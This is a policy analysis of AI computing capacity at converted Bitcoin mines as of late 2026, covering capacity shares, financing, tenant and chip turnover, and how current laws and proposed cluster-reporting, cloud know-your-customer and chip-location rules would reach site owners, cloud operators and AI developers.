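On 1 September 2026, the sites in Globaia's copy had about 13.9 million H100-equivalents and 13.3 GW of IT power running. Six entries are on former mining sites: Denton, Marble, Dalton, Helios and the two at Lake Mariner. Together they had about 654,000 H100-equivalents (4.7% of the total) and 587 MW (4.4%). Including Ellendale, a campus that the former miner Applied Digital built for CoreWeave, would raise these shares to 5.4% and 4.9%.

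Former miners own the chips in a much smaller share of the capacity. The data does not seem to include any of IREN's sites. Adding IREN's 93 MW to the total would give IREN a 0.7% share, or 0.4% if only Horizon 1 counts as a large site. HIVE and Bitdeer have too few GPUs to change this much. The data lists Cipher as the owner at Barber Lake, which was not running yet, but this probably refers to the building, because the rent Cipher receives is far too low to pay for chips as well.

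About a twentieth of the AI computing power at large sites is at former mines, but former miners own less than a hundredth of the large-site total. CoreWeave owns 80% of the computing power at the six former-mine entries. It once mined Ethereum, but it doesn't count as a former miner here because it did not build its sites for mining. If it did count, former miners would own at least 5.4% of the computing power in the data, including CoreWeave's chips at sites that were never mines.

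The estimate could be too low because the data misses some converted mines. The data shows 355 MW running at Core Scientific's three listed sites on 1 September, but the company was already billing CoreWeave for 437 MW in mid-July. Muskogee may account for part of the gap, since its projected start in the data is no earlier than the end of the year.

Epoch's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in December. If no converted mines were missing from it, they would have only about 2% of the world total. Their true share is probably higher, since the database is more likely to miss small sites.

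Counting contracted capacity as running would cause a much larger error. The former miners in the table have about 4.9 GW contracted or planned, more than five times what they have running, and some of it is at new sites that were never mines. Dividing 4.9 GW by Epoch AI's later total of 15.7 GW for 99 sites would put former miners' share of large-site AI computing at 31%, compared with about 6% using the running figure.

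Even with good data, it is easy to count planned computing power as already running. Globaia's monthly series draws a straight line from one estimate to the next, so it shows about 176,000 H100-equivalents at Barber Lake on 1 December 2026. The dated entry for the site gives 30 December as the date its first phase is expected to be running.

Plans are better compared with other plans. In the September projections, the six entries grow to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by January 2029, but the total grows to 64 million, so their share falls to 2.5%. Adding what Riot, Hut 8, IREN and Core Scientific have contracted at other former mines would bring the share back to roughly 5 or 6%. The projections also leave out many sites by other companies, so conversions are probably at best keeping pace with the rest of the industry.

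### New operators that were never miners

The number of companies selling AI computing would be growing even if no Bitcoin miners had converted their sites. 赵 reports in *3个月狂砸600亿美元！Anthropic再签91亿算力大单，与比特币矿企Riot达成长约* that Anthropic signed a $10 billion deal with Volta Infra, an infrastructure start-up then only a few months old, shortly before its $9.1 billion Rockdale lease with Riot. In May 2026, Anthropic had also agreed to buy nearly $45 billion of computing from xAI, which is not a former miner either.

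赵 calls the Volta Infra deal a cloud contract, but uses the same term for Riot's lease, which doesn't include chips, so Volta Infra may be another landlord that supplies only buildings. If it does supply the chips, and charges $10 million to $17 million per megawatt a year for five years, the deal would cover about 120 to 200 MW. Volta Infra, which has no mining sites, could then be running about enough computing power for one of the largest training runs of 2026.

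Other newer cloud companies already have large sites running. Nebius in New Jersey, Nscale in Portugal and Firmus in Melbourne together had about 135,000 H100-equivalents on 1 September, around 1% of the total in Globaia's copy. They used 124 MW, slightly more than IREN, and none of the three sites appears to be a former Bitcoin mine. The data includes a projected addition of about 265,000 H100-equivalents by Nscale in Norway by the end of 2026. Microsoft, IREN's largest customer, is also the confirmed or likely user of the Nebius site and both Nscale sites.

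So far, converted mines seem to have done more to help CoreWeave grow than to create new companies like it. About 70% of CoreWeave's computing power at the listed sites is at former mines, and the company might have grown more slowly if it had had to wait for new grid connections.

### Financing in autumn 2026

Anyone who wants to buy chips for a former mine has to raise billions of dollars, and this became harder in autumn 2026. Cape Fear Advisors lists how far share prices fell between 30 September and 6 November:

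| Company | Fall in share price |
|---|---|
| Cipher | 58.6% |
| IREN | 47.1% |
| CoreWeave | 46.7% |
| Nebius | 45.1% |
| Core Scientific | 26.4% |
| TeraWulf | 23.2% |
| Nasdaq Composite index | 8.5% |

Nebius never mined Bitcoin, but its shares fell about as far as IREN's, so investors were evidently worried about AI clouds in general. Shares of Core Scientific and TeraWulf, which rent out space and own no AI chips, fell less, but Cipher's fell the most even though it also mainly rents out space. Shares of Microsoft, a customer of several of these companies, rose 3.5%.

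A company with a low share price has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount, so it has more reason to borrow. Its interest rate depends heavily on who backs the tenant's payments. IREN borrowed at 6% for its Microsoft contract, while some of CoreWeave's bonds yielded over 16% in November. Riot did not yet have its project loans when it announced the Corsicana lease. Lenders seem to have become more selective, though the evidence is mostly interest rates rather than published loan terms.

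Customers are paying for a larger share of the chips upfront. IREN's newest five-year contract requires a prepayment of 90% of the GPU cost. Cape Fear Advisors calculates from IREN's filings that Microsoft's prepayment is 33.3% on the same basis. At IREN's illustrative prices, the 90% equals a little over 1.6 years of fees. IREN owns the chips, but a customer that has paid 90% of their cost has a strong interest in what happens to them if IREN fails, and it may ask for rights over them in the contract.

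Tight financing therefore mostly favours large companies. A former miner whose tenant is backed by Microsoft or Google can still borrow at reasonable rates, while one that wants to buy GPUs to serve many small customers may not be able to. A slump could also help smaller companies, by causing defaults that free up chips or buildings.

### Capacity without a tenant

Some former miners have more electrical capacity than they have customers for. Bitdeer had not signed a large AI contract by May 2026, and IREN has not bought chips for its 2 GW Sweetwater site.

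Large companies have usually taken over capacity like this. In 2021 the power company Talen was planning a nuclear-powered cryptocurrency mine and data center in Pennsylvania. By January 2023 it had a 48 MW shell there with no tenant, according to Globaia's data. Amazon bought the campus in March 2024 for $650 million. Applied Digital began building at Ellendale in October 2023, and CoreWeave signed its first lease there in May 2025. AMD took the second building that Core Scientific was planning at Muskogee.

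The next empty site will probably go to a similar buyer as long as power is scarce. If demand fell, a smaller company would have a better chance of getting a site but would find it harder to borrow money for the chips.

### A tenant that fails

If Fluidstack stopped paying at Lake Mariner, Google would have to pay instead, take over the lease or, in some cases, pay to be released from its obligation. AMD has a weaker right to step in for Core Scientific's unnamed tenant.

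CoreWeave's leases with Core Scientific and Galaxy do not seem to have a similar backstop. If CoreWeave failed, the future of about 523,000 H100-equivalents at those landlords' listed sites would be uncertain. CoreWeave's main users would want the machines to keep running, so the most likely successor is one of those users, another large cloud company, or CoreWeave itself under new owners.

When Core Scientific was still mainly a mining company, one of its tenants, the cryptocurrency lender Celsius, went bankrupt. Celsius kept about 37,000 mining machines at Core Scientific's sites when it failed in July 2022. Core Scientific could not switch them off until January 2023, after the two companies had argued in court over unpaid power bills. American bankruptcy law generally prevents landlords and lenders from acting against a bankrupt company without the court's permission. A failure at CoreWeave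 would probably take time to resolve too, giving regulators some time to find out who would take over the chips.

### Chips that lenders can take

A lender whose loan is secured by GPUs can seize and sell them after a default, subject to the same court protection. It would probably try to sell the whole cluster in place, along with the customer's contract, since uninstalled chips earn no revenue. Few buyers have enough money, power and staff for a frontier-scale cluster, so the most likely buyer would be the current user or a large cloud company. Broadcom would have a large say in who bought the cluster at Lake Mariner.

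IREN lost Bitcoin mining machines after two of its subsidiaries defaulted in late 2022 on more than $100 million of NYDIG loans secured by the machines. A court later put the subsidiaries' assets under a receiver. IREN kept its sites and grid connections and could install other machines there. If the same thing happened with GPUs, one company could end up with the site and another with the chips, and a regulator would have to trace them separately.

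No lender seems to have taken over an AI cluster of this size so far.

### Older chips and expired contracts

Owners can also resell chips without anyone defaulting. Performing 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would take about 37,000 H100s, which would cost about $1.5 billion at Pilz and Heim's 2023 prices, or about $40,000 for each chip and its share of the equipment. At a quarter of that price, a buyer could get them for less than $400 million. H100 servers can also run on air cooling if the racks are not too full, which would suit a small mine that can't afford liquid cooling. Resale is therefore the most likely way for a large cluster to reach a company that no regulator is watching.

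It hasn't become that cheap yet, as rental prices for some older GPUs rose sharply in 2026. The largest handover of older chips so far also went to a leading developer. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI site in Memphis with more than 220,000 GPUs, mostly H100s (about 276,000 H100-equivalents in total). SpaceXAI kept the chips, but Globaia assumes in its data that Anthropic started using them around 1 June, within a month of the announcement.

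Many more older chips could become available when the current five-year contracts expire, mostly from about 2031. At Lake Mariner, Anthropic's chip lease will end years before Fluidstack's lease on the buildings. The TPUs there would probably stay with Anthropic or go to another company that already knows how to program them.

IREN would have more freedom to choose once its Microsoft contract ends. If it completes the Microsoft order, it will still own about 76,000 GB300s, equivalent to 190,000 H100s. Microsoft might renew at a lower price, or IREN might replace the chips with newer ones that earn more from the same power. If IREN keeps them, it could rent them to almost anyone. By then they would be far behind the newest sites, but together they could still perform 10^26 FLOP in about 18 days.

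No contract of that size has expired yet. In a much smaller precedent, CoreWeave left its host, Core Scientific, in 2022 and came back in 2024.

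## Which rules in force reach site owners, chip owners and AI developers

Chips at a former mine can pass to a new user, so it matters who already has legal duties at these sites. The rules in force in December 2026 apply when a company develops a large model, signs a pledge, exports chips or uses a lot of electricity. A developer that trains a large enough model has duties wherever it trains. A site owner has duties mainly because of the electricity it uses, and a cloud operator at an American site has very few. None of these rules requires the site owner or the cloud operator to tell an American regulator what a customer is training.

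### Laws on developing large models

| Law | Training compute | Revenue test | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million for the stricter duties | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million for the main duties | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |

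Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 FLOP on it. The total includes later stages such as fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks) and reinforcement learning. The number of sites doesn't matter, so Anthropic couldn't get below the threshold by splitting a run between Corsicana and Rockdale.

In California, every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. The state can fine these larger developers up to $1 million per violation, which is about equal to five hours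 of rent at the Corsicana site.

As amended in 2026, New York's law resembles California's, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It applies to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. Training a frontier model at Lake Mariner could therefore bring a developer under the law even if it had no customers in the state. The law might apply to G42 if it ever trained a large enough model in the two buildings its subsidiary Core42 rents there.

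The federal government opposes many state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

The EU threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. Reaching it in 90 days takes about 3,700 H100-equivalents and 3 to 4 MW of IT power, a small share of the power at a typical converted mine. Northern Data's roughly 22,000 GPUs could reach it in about two weeks if they were all used together. The EU law applies to companies that put a model on the European market, wherever they trained it. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

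A company that modifies someone else's published model can also come under the EU rules. The Commission's guidelines generally treat the company as the developer of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For an original trained with 10^26 FLOP, a cluster of 37,000 H100-equivalents would exceed that threshold in about a month.

All three laws cover only general-purpose models, so a developer isn't covered just because it uses a lot of compute. If Jane Street trained a very large model purely to predict prices, for example, the laws might well not apply.

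Riot and Core Scientific lease out buildings, AI XPV Platform owns chips, and IREN sells time on chips. None of these activities makes a company an AI developer, but the laws may still affect these companies through their contracts. The EU requires developers of the largest models to protect the "physical infrastructure of the model" as well as the model itself. A developer at a former mine would probably have to write some of that protection into its lease, since the landlord often controls the gates and the cooling equipment.

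Regulators depend on the developer to count its own FLOP and notify them. A cloud operator may know that a customer rented 40,000 GPUs for three months, but these laws don't require the operator to report that.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence applies only to companies that signed it. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Trump posted the text on 29 September 2026 with six signatures, which Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, lists:

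- Dario Amodei for Anthropic
- Sundar Pichai for Google
- Mark Zuckerberg for Meta
- Jensen Huang for Nvidia
- Greg Brockman for OpenAI
- Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models

No former miner signed, nor did CoreWeave or Fluidstack, and *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) lists none of them as guests. The heads of AMD and Broadcom, which both have a large part in projects at former mines, were on the guest list, but neither company signed. The same six companies met officials on 3 December to set deadlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

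The absence of Microsoft and Amazon from the accord is more surprising, because Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the other companies agreed to it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). The accord leaves out two of the three largest cloud companies, which makes it narrower than most targeted regimes would be.

The text is under 400 words long. Signatories agree to monitor what their models can do in areas such as biology and to keep them from hacking other systems. Each company should have an internal team for this work, an outside auditor to check it and an independent board committee to oversee it. Deutscher notes that the six companies had already adopted several of these practices.

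The accord had no timetable until the December meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the new dates:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
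| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline, and the pledges are still voluntary. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer quoted in New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), asked who would punish a company that broke the pledges. Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". The text leaves open the possibility of turning the pledges into law later.

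The accord's commitments cover a company's models wherever it trains them, so Anthropic's auditor can examine a model that Anthropic trains at a rented former mine. But the accord gives nobody a way to find a developer that hasn't signed. Nvidia's signature doesn't help with this, because the commitments cover the safety of models and don't restrict who may buy Nvidia's chips.

### Export controls

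American export controls apply when someone sends a controlled chip abroad, and a chip that goes from Dell to a building in Texas has not left the country. The main threshold for data center chips uses a measure called total processing performance:

total processing performance = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The threshold is 4,800, so the controls cover the H100 and all the newer Nvidia chips at former mines. But they don't require a site owner or cloud operator in the United States to get a licence to install these chips, or to tell the government how many it has.

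That is also true of foreign companies with American sites. IREN, which has its headquarters in Sydney, can fill Childress with GB300s without an export licence. Core42's parent, G42, is in the United Arab Emirates, where the same chips would need one. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, or about 87,500 H100-equivalents. Core42's buildings at Lake Mariner hold about 72,000, which needed no export licence because the site is in New York.

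Whether chips shipped to a site abroad need a licence depends on the country and on who owns the company. Shipments to China, the Emirates and several dozen other countries need one. Shipments to Canada, Australia and Spain, where IREN has or plans sites, are generally exempt, but a company headquartered in China would need a licence even for a data center in Canada.

Licensing policy also changes quickly. Until January 2026, the Commerce Department presumed that it would refuse licenses to sell China chips about as powerful as Nvidia's H200. It now considers those sales case by case. If that market stays open, an owner of older chips like Northern Data's might eventually have more places to sell them.

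Remote use is the largest gap. The Commerce Department has long treated renting out computing time as a service, separate from exporting the chip. In guidance issued in May 2025, the department warned that a company may need a licence if it knows that a customer will train a model for a Chinese organisation's military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. An ordinary commercial developer from China doesn't fit that description, so it could probably rent a cluster at a former mine in Texas lawfully, even if it couldn't buy the same chips and ship them home.

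Resale within the United States doesn't need an export licence either. If a lender seized a cluster at a former mine and sold it to another American company, export controls would apply only if the buyer later tried to move the chips abroad. The controls help keep chips out of certain countries, but they aren't designed to track who owns chips within the United States.

### Rules on electricity use

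Texas regulators know more about former mines than AI regulators do. A 2023 law requires cryptocurrency mines on ERCOT's grid that can draw more than 75 MW to register with the state's Public Utility Commission. Owners report each mine's location, ownership, and current and expected power use. Riot's two mines and IREN's mine at Childress all exceed the threshold.

However, the register covers mines, and a site that has stopped mining no longer fits the definition. A full conversion to AI hosting therefore seems to remove a site from the register just as its computers become relevant to AI policy.

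SB 6, the Texas law of June 2025, covers new grid connections of at least 75 MW, whether for a Bitcoin mine, an AI data center or a factory. Applicants must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that they control the land, describe their backup generators and disclose whether they have made similar requests elsewhere in the state. Sites that connected after 2025 also need the remote shutdown equipment described earlier.

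The law applies less clearly to former miners than to new developers. A mine that connected to the grid years ago can probably replace its computers without going through the new process, as long as it doesn't ask for more power. It is less clear whether a mine that expands must go through it. Riot's mine at Corsicana uses about 400 MW, and Anthropic's lease will need far more, but Riot already has approval for 1 GW. Sweetwater, IREN's planned 2 GW site, is more likely to fall under the new rules because it was still under construction in late 2026.

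Federal energy surveys have been harder to carry out. In January 2024 the US Energy Information Administration ordered miners to answer an emergency survey about their electricity use, which had no questions about AI. Riot, then a miner and now a host for frontier AI, sued within weeks, along with a trade group, the Texas Blockchain Council. A judge temporarily blocked the survey, and the agency agreed to drop it and destroy the answers it had already received. In 2026 the agency began pilot surveys of data centers in a few regions, including Texas. These cover electricity, cooling and servers, but not which models the servers train.

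The EU has a permanent rule requiring owners of data centers with at least 500 kW of IT power to report their energy use every year. IREN's planned site at Badajoz, Spain, would be hundreds of times over that threshold, but its reports would not identify the AI developers using it.

The White House also has a voluntary pledge on electricity costs. BingX's *US Tech Giants Sign White House "Ratepayer Protection" Pledge* lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI as promising to cover their data centers' energy needs without shifting the cost to consumers. No former miner is on that list, although former miners hold the grid connections at the sites they rent out. Microsoft and Amazon signed this pledge but not the safety accord, so a company's presence on one White House list is weak evidence of whether it will be on another.

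Electricity rules still help officials find sites. They give officials an address, an owner and a figure in megawatts, which an analyst can use to estimate how many chips the site could power. They don't show what the chips are doing, so officials would have to ask someone else for that information.

### Three deals under these rules

The table gives the company that each kind of rule would reach in two real deals and one invented one.

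| Trigger | Riot leasing to Anthropic | IREN selling to Microsoft | IREN selling to a new developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing a large model | Anthropic | Microsoft or its customer, depending on who trains | The new developer |
| Signing the accord | Anthropic | Nobody, unless a signatory rents from Microsoft | Nobody |
| Exporting chips | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Using electricity | Riot | IREN | IREN |

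#### Riot and Anthropic

Anthropic has far more than $500 million in revenue and sells its models in Europe. All three laws would therefore apply to a frontier model it trained at Corsicana after the first power arrives in September 2027, regardless of the site's history as a Bitcoin mine.

Anthropic has also signed the accord, so by then it should have an auditor. Riot's duties concern the site's electricity. If Anthropic's chips go straight to Texas, nobody needs an export licence for them.

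A regulator would know who the developer was and where to send questions, but would have little independent evidence to check the answers against.

#### IREN and Microsoft

At Childress, which company has the developer's duties depends on who uses the computing capacity that Microsoft buys. If Microsoft trains its own model there, it is the developer. Training on Horizon 1 could reach the EU threshold in about a week and the American ones in about 70 days. If Microsoft resells the capacity, the duties apply to whichever customer trains the model. Serving a finished model to users wouldn't add to its training compute.

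IREN owns the chips but has no duties under the three laws in either case. Neither IREN nor Microsoft has signed the accord. If OpenAI were the final user, its pledges would cover its models, but a smaller Microsoft customer would have made no pledges. A list that left out Microsoft would therefore miss this contract, even though Microsoft is one of the world's largest companies.

IREN bought the GPUs from Dell for use in Texas, so the export rules don't apply to the purchase. The electricity rules apply to IREN as the site owner, but the information collected under them would be much the same if the buildings still held mining machines.

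#### IREN and a new developer

Suppose an American start-up with $100 million in annual revenue rents 40 MW of IT power from IREN at Childress for 90 days. The rental would cost about $400 million at IREN's recent price for a short contract. It would give the start-up a little over 37,000 H100-equivalents, enough to train a model using just over 10^26 FLOP. No such deal is known, and IREN might not agree to one.

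SB 53 would make the start-up a frontier developer as soon as it began training. The start-up would have to publish a report if it released the model, and tell California about any critical safety incident. But it wouldn't have to publish a safety framework, and the law's fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's main duties would not apply either. A start-up can raise billions of dollars before it earns $500 million a year, so some companies that can easily afford a frontier-scale run fall below the revenue threshold.

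European law would be stricter because it has no revenue test and the training run would be ten times over its threshold. The start-up would have to notify the Commission if it planned to sell the model in Europe. It could avoid the European rules by selling only in the United States or keeping the model for its own use.

The start-up might also stop its run after 80 days, at about 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP. California and New York would then treat the start-up like any smaller developer, although its model would probably be nearly as capable as one from the full run.

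Moving the run to Mackenzie in British Columbia would change little. IREN could generally send the chips to Canada without a licence, and the start-up could use them remotely from anywhere in the United States. The Texas electricity rules would no longer apply, but California's law would still apply to the start-up if it was based in California.

In a managed service, IREN could estimate from its job records that the run had passed 10^26 FLOP, but it would have no duty to tell anyone. California's attorney general could try to get the records in an investigation, but would first need a reason to suspect the run had happened.

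## Proposals to regulate computing clusters, clouds and chips

Several American proposals would give cloud operators like IREN duties they don't have under current law. They would apply to a company because it holds enough chips, rents out computing or exports hardware, so they could cover a former miner that rules aimed at the largest AI companies would miss. None appears to have been in force in early December 2026.

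### Reporting large clusters

President Biden's executive order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect reports on large AI models and on large computing clusters. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster would have to report its location and total computing power. The order, which appears in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), set three initial conditions for a large cluster:

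- The machines are together in a single data center.
- Network links of over 100 gigabits per second connect them.
- Their theoretical maximum speed is at least 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning large models. That September it proposed a permanent rule that would require companies to report once they crossed a threshold, without waiting to be contacted.

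The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) kept the figure of 10^20 but raised the network speed to over 300 gigabits per second and dropped the single-site condition. It also excluded the extra speed that chipmakers advertise for calculations that can skip zeros. Companies would notify Commerce every quarter, including about clusters they planned to acquire within six months, and would then have 30 days to answer its questions. Commerce would keep the answers confidential.

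The Commerce Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters, and called them all "well-resourced technology companies". It expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total, which is about eight weeks of one person's time per company if 15 companies report.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the rule. The entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* in AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists the order as defunct. The proposed rule relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industry. A later president could revive the rule without a new AI law, as long as Congress keeps that act in force.

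### The 10^20 threshold at converted mines

An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the threshold works out as:

10^20 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) = about 50,500 H100-equivalents

At Helios's ratio of chips to power, that many chips would need about 42 MW of IT power, or 58 MW from the grid under Epoch AI's usual assumption. A medium-sized mine converted to AI could therefore cross the threshold.

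The table applies the threshold to clusters that were running by late 2026. Speeds are in units of 10^20 operations per second, so any cluster with a speed of 1 or more would meet the threshold.

| Cluster | H100-equivalents | Speed at 8-bit | Speed at 16-bit | Likely to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denton | 253,000 | 5.0 | 2.5 | CoreWeave |
| Lake Mariner, Anthropic's part | 176,000 | 3.5 | 1.7 | AI XPV Platform or Anthropic |
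| Helios, first building | 160,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 | CoreWeave |
| Lake Mariner, Core42's part | 72,000 | 1.4 | 0.7 | Core42 |
| Childress, Horizon 1 | 48,000 | 0.95 | 0.5 | IREN, if it crossed the threshold |
| Dalton, first phase | 32,000 | 0.6 | 0.3 | CoreWeave, if it crossed the threshold |

The 2024 proposal didn't specify which number format to use when measuring a cluster's speed. This omission matters most for the smaller clusters. Core42's chips are above the threshold at 8-bit precision and below it at 16-bit. Horizon 1 is just below it at 8-bit, but its GB300s are about three times as fast at 4-bit, which would put the building at 2.9 × 10^20 operations per second. IREN could reply that few developers train models with 4-bit numbers. A company near the threshold would have a reason to choose the format that kept it below.

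Export controls mostly avoid this problem because they measure chips by total processing performance, on which an H100 scores the same at 8-bit and 16-bit precision. If a cluster threshold used the same units, the choice between those two formats would not affect whether a cluster met it, though newer chips would still score higher at 4-bit.

The threshold is also higher than a developer needs for a large training run. A cluster at the threshold could perform 10^26 FLOP in 33 days at 35% utilisation. Dalton's first phase, which is well below the threshold, could do so in about 52 days at 8-bit precision. CoreWeave would not have to report that cluster. Commerce would learn of the run only from the developer, since the proposal separately required developers to report any training run above 10^26 FLOP.

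### What counts as one cluster

Horizon 1 alone falls just short of the threshold, but two such buildings would reach 1.9 × 10^20. They would count together under the 2023 order if neighbouring buildings were a "single datacenter", and under the 2024 proposal if fast links joined them. Even before linking them, IREN would probably have had to file under the proposal if it planned to connect a second building to Horizon 1 within six months.

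It is also unclear whether Commerce would count Core42's two buildings at Lake Mariner together. If it counted them separately, the larger one would need to hold about 70% of the chips to cross the threshold.

The 2024 wording could also treat distant sites as one, but it is unclear whether a long fiber link, such as one between Dalton and Denton, would count as "data center networking". An owner could avoid reporting by leaving its buildings unconnected, but it would then lose much of the ability to train one model across them.

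A bigger weakness is that neither version added up a company's separate clusters. At the end of 2024, CoreWeave's data centers held an average of about 8,000 GPUs each, less than a sixth of the threshold even if every GPU was an H100. CoreWeave may have had one cluster large enough to report, but a rule that counted all its chips would have covered it much more reliably.

The duty to report fell on whoever acquired, developed or came into possession of the cluster. At Helios, that is clearly CoreWeave, not its landlord, Galaxy. At Lake Mariner, it could be AI XPV Platform, Anthropic or Fluidstack. The proposal didn't define possession, so more than one of these companies might have had to report. Duplicate reports would be a small nuisance, and Commerce could check them against each other.

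Such a rule would be most useful for identifying tenants that landlords don't name. The 120 MW that Core Scientific has leased to an unnamed cloud company at Dalton could power about 145,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three times the threshold. Whoever held those chips would have to identify itself to Commerce, even if the public never learned its name.

The proposal covered American companies, including their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. It would therefore cover IREN's chips in Texas, but perhaps not those in Canada, because its parent company is Australian.

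### Cloud operators that check their customers

A cluster report shows where the chips are, but not necessarily who is using them. Biden told Congress in *House Document 118-75* that the 2023 order added separate record-keeping and reporting requirements for foreign users of American cloud services.

Commerce proposed the details in January 2024. American cloud operators would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any deal that could let such a customer train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Commerce did not finalise that rule either.

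In December 2024, U.S. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties proposed similar checks in the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. Cloud operators and sellers of advanced chips would have had to record a foreign customer's name, its ultimate owners and where it would use the product. Companies that failed to comply could have been fined up to $1 million a day. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

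Both proposals would cover CoreWeave and IREN regardless of size. A Chinese developer can now often lawfully rent a cluster at a former mine in Texas, and the operator would have to check the developer's identity. But the checks would apply only to foreign customers, so IREN could rent 40 MW to an American start-up without telling anyone. The bill also would not have required Dell to check an IREN subsidiary incorporated in the United States, even though the parent is Australian.

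Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a scheme modelled on banks' identity checks. Cloud operators would keep records on customers that use frontier-scale computing and report those that pose a high risk. The government would adjust the threshold for frontier-scale computing over time so that ordinary customers stayed outside the scheme. Egan and Heim see an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a cloud operator can cut off a customer's access at any moment, which isn't possible with a chip the customer has already bought.

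*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud operators could secure the hardware, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce the rules. It argues that operators can often tell whether customers are training or serving a model, and estimate how much computing they have used, without seeing their data or model. That would matter for bare-machine contracts like Microsoft's at Horizon 1.

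These checks work less well when several companies are involved. IREN would identify Microsoft, and Microsoft would have to identify any customer it resold the capacity to. A developer could also rent 15,000 H100-equivalents from each of three operators. Each rental might fall below the reporting threshold, so a regulator would have to combine the operators' records to notice the total.

### What a landlord could do

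A landlord like Riot sells space and power, so it isn't a cloud operator under these proposals and has no computing customers to check. Romney's bill came closest to giving it a duty, because it would have required the owner of a "covered data center" to report the facility's location and the owner's name. But the bill defined a data center as a set of machines. At Helios, CoreWeave owns the machines and Galaxy owns the building, so it's unclear which of them would have had to file.

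Landlords could still take on parts of the roles that Heim and colleagues describe:

| Role | What a landlord could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Securing the hardware | Control entry and report stolen equipment | Can't protect the tenant's software |
| Keeping records | Record the tenant's name, IT power and electricity use | May not know the tenant's customers |
| Verifying use | Check whether the tenant's reported capacity fits the power it draws | Can't identify the model or reliably measure a training run |
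| Enforcing rules | Cut power to a hall after a lawful order | Would stop everything else in the hall too |

The simplest useful rule would require landlords to notify the regulator confidentially whenever they leased more than about 40 MW of IT power for AI. This would take little work, since the lease already contains the information. Hut 8 would have had to tell the regulator the name of its "developer of frontier AI models", and Core Scientific the name of its undisclosed cloud company. But the notice would identify only the direct tenant, and the regulator would have to lower the 40 MW threshold as chips became more efficient.

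One bill would apply directly to sites. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in March 2026. It would halt new AI data centers and expansions above 20 MW if they delivered at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or used liquid cooling, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. Nearly every large conversion meets those conditions. A new building at an old mine would presumably count as construction, but it is less clear whether refitting an existing hall would. The sponsor's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), defines a data center as "a facility or connected facilities", so a company might not avoid the moratorium by dividing a campus into small buildings.

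The moratorium bill would also have the Energy Department publish quarterly reports on every AI data center. PolicyRisk, which summarises bills, says the reports would include energy use and "financial vehicles". They could publicly identify companies such as AI XPV Platform, although reporting is a small part of the bill, which mainly aims to stop construction.

### Location checks on chips

A rule could also apply to the chips themselves, regardless of who owns the site. The best-known proposal, the Chip Security Act, aims to stop smuggling to China. Senator Tom Cotton's version would require advanced chips for export to have, within 180 days, a way to verify their location, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. Companies with export licences would have to tell the Commerce Department if a chip turned up somewhere unexpected or someone tampered with it. The U.S. House of Representatives'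 July 2025 draft, *Chip Security Act* (2025), would instead have the department issue standards for such security features.

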